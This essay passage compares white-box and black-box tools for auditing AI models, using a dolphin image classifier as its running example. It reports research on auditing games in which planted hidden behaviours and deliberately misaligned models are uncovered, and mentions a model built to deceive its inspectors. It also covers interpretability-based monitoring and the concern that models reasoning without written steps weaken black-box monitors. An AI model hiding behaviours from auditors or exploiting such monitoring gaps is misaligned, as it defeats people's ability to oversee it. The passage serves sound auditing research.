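In an earlier version of the experiment, the white-box tools did unrealistically well on the secret word. The models had trained on little besides their secrets, which left an unusually strong pattern in their activations. The researchers fixed this by adding at least ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

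In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied this effect by running a model on 10,000 unrelated web texts before and after its extra training. They subtracted one set of activations from the other, using only the first few words of each text. When they translated the average difference into words, it revealed the subject of the training. A GPT-5 agent with this information was more than twice as good at naming the general subject as agents that could only prompt the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

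Minder and colleagues suspect that this effect comes from overfitting to narrow data, and mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed it. If the effect were general, it would be the strongest argument for white-box tools. But a dolphin classifier learns its shortcut from the same photos as everything else, so there is little reason to expect such an obvious trace.

A newer white-box tool is harder to dismiss. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. If the description leaves out too much, the second copy can't rebuild them. Agents given these descriptions outperformed the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed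 without access to that model's training data.

Other comparisons show little difference between black-box and white-box tools. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) looked for differences in behaviour between two models. Having a language model describe the differences worked about as well as using a sparse autoencoder.

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models, which their Chinese developer trains to censor politically sensitive topics, rather than planting anything in a model themselves. They asked the models 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. One task was to detect which answers were false. Asking the censored model to judge its own answers worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored one. Linear probes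 on the activations, a white-box tool, were about as accurate and took less compute.

A model built to deceive its inspectors is harder to catch, and Sheshadri and colleagues mention one auditing game in which black-box access was not enough.

These experiments don't support a rule that auditors need white-box tools to find a hidden behaviour. However, they don't test the stronger global claim that a model has no hidden behaviour, which is what approving the dolphin classifier would mean. Auditors in these games succeeded by finding a behaviour planted in the model, and none had to establish that there was nothing to find.

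### Working without the internals

Many investigators can only use black-box tools, because the developer won't share the model's weights. These tools also keep working if the developer changes the architecture, which was Rumbelow's reason for preferring them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, and that black-box results are certain to match how the system behaves in practice. This is true only of the inputs tested, but it makes those results hard for a developer to dispute. If the classifier labels a photo of empty sea "dolphin", the developer can't reply that the auditor misread a feature.

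The auditing games make black-box access look slightly better than it often is. Their best black-box tools required the auditor to start the model's reply, write the user's side of the conversation or drop the chat format. Cywiński and colleagues count all of these methods as black-box but note that some go beyond standard access. In *AuditBench*, an auditor with an ordinary chat window would have had only the 35.5% result.

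Developers who refuse white-box access usually cite the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could either run their tools remotely on the developer's computers, without being able to copy the model, or work at the developer's offices. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Inspections like these would be excessive for a dolphin survey, where someone can test the classifier by painting a background blue in a few minutes.

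### Interpretability teams change their aims

The dolphin commenter hoped that researchers would find a circuit and then work out everything that activates it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has expressed a similar hope about jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. People can now discover a jailbreak only by trying it, but looking inside the model might make it possible to block all jailbreaks systematically.

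Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain models completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to try to break networks into understandable components and describe how these interact. It now focuses on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour and investigating incidents. Tools that translate activations into text have become good enough to use in monitors, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

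One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that black-box monitoring may get worse. Auditors of language models often read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and newer models can solve more problems without writing any. This concern doesn't apply to the dolphin classifier, which never wrote any reasoning.

The change does matter for the dolphin argument, which pairs white-box tools with global claims. A text description of activations explains what a model was computing on one input, so it is a local explanation, like LIME's. The description for a stranded dolphin might therefore not mention blue water, just as LIME's explanation doesn't.

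### Models that people can read directly

A developer can also avoid the choice by building a model that needs no separate explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should do this for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black-box models. An explanation that matched a black-box model perfectly would amount to the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere.

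The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations in *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* to use methods that are as interpretable as possible, where these suit the task. ICO calls a model a "black box" if people can't understand its workings, so a neural network counts even if the auditor has every weight. It says organisations should use a black-box model only after considering its risks and checking that suitable explanation tools exist, and should record their reasons. ICO also reports that some banks and insurers train black-box models for comparison but use interpretable ones for decisions about customers.

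This advice concerns decisions that affect people, so it wouldn't apply to a dolphin survey. The ICO also accepts that the most effective methods for classifying images are likely to be opaque. Such methods are hard to avoid even if the classifier's last step is a readable decision tree that checks whether the background is blue and whether a dolphin's shape is present. Anyone reading the tree for the mixed classifier would see the rule "if blue, answer 'dolphin'" and delete it. But the tree would probably need a neural network to determine from 150,528 pixel values whether a dolphin's shape is present. If that network learned from photos in which 96% of the dolphins were at sea, it could use blue water as evidence of a dolphin's shape. The classifier would then still rely on the background, even though the tree looked correct.

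A better design might remove the background from each photo before it reaches the classifier. The claim that background colour can't matter would then depend on the program that removes the background. If that program left a rim of water around an animal, or mistook a patch of waves for one, some of the blue would still reach the classifier.

For organisations that do use opaque models, ICO warns that explanation tools won't give a full picture, and wants the people who rely on a model to know this. Its checklist asks for local and global explanations and for counterfactuals. It also asks for *interaction effects*, which measure how far the influence of one feature depends on another. These are very informative about the dolphin classifier. Take the four grey-replacement outputs for a dolphin at sea, add the outputs for the intact photo and the fully grey one, and subtract the outputs for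 the two photos with one segment left:

$$v(b,s)+v(\varnothing)-v(b)-v(s).$$

For the mixed classifier this is 1 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −1, and for the classifier that needs both blue water and a dolphin it is 1 + 0 − 0 − 0 = 1, although their Shapley scores were identical. The shape-only classifier gets 0, because its response to the animal doesn't depend on the background. An investigator can calculate this by running the model four times, without looking inside it.

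### Matching the tool to the question

White-box access to the dolphin classifier adds little when the question is about one photo or a colour the investigator already suspects. It is more useful when the investigator doesn't know what to suspect, although counting the training photos takes less work and is worth doing first.

A claim that something can never happen is the hardest to establish. Even if the classifier correctly labels all of about 3,000 randomly chosen survey photos without a dolphin, it could plausibly get almost 1 in 1,000 such photos wrong. In a survey with a million of them, it could then report nearly 1,000 dolphins that aren't there. That may be acceptable, depending on the survey's purpose. If it isn't, the investigator needs a proof, a set of inputs small enough to test completely, or a classifier that never receives the background.

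| Question | Tool | Access | On the dolphin classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did this photo get this answer? | Remove each part, alone and together, and compare the outputs | Outputs | At sea, the mixed classifier answers "dolphin" until both the water and the animal are gone, so either was enough. On sand, the answer depended on the animal. |
| Does blue matter? | A test photo made for the purpose | Outputs | Paint water over the dolphin. The mixed classifier still answers "dolphin", and the shape-only classifier doesn't. |
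| Is there a shortcut nobody suspects? | Counts of the training data, then explanations of varied photos, then a search through internal features | Training data, outputs and weights | The counts point to blue water. The rare trigger could take about 3,000 random photos to find, or 30,000 runs that each switch on one feature in a photo of a cat, provided that the colour has a feature of its own. |
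| Can it never answer "dolphin" without a dolphin? | A complete test of a small set, a proof about a larger one, or a design that rules the fault out | Outputs for a complete test, weights for a proof, control of the design for the last | One photo of empty sea disproves the claim for the mixed classifier. For the shape-only classifier, 16.8 million runs would prove it for one cat on every plain background, but nobody can yet prove it for every photo from a survey plane. |
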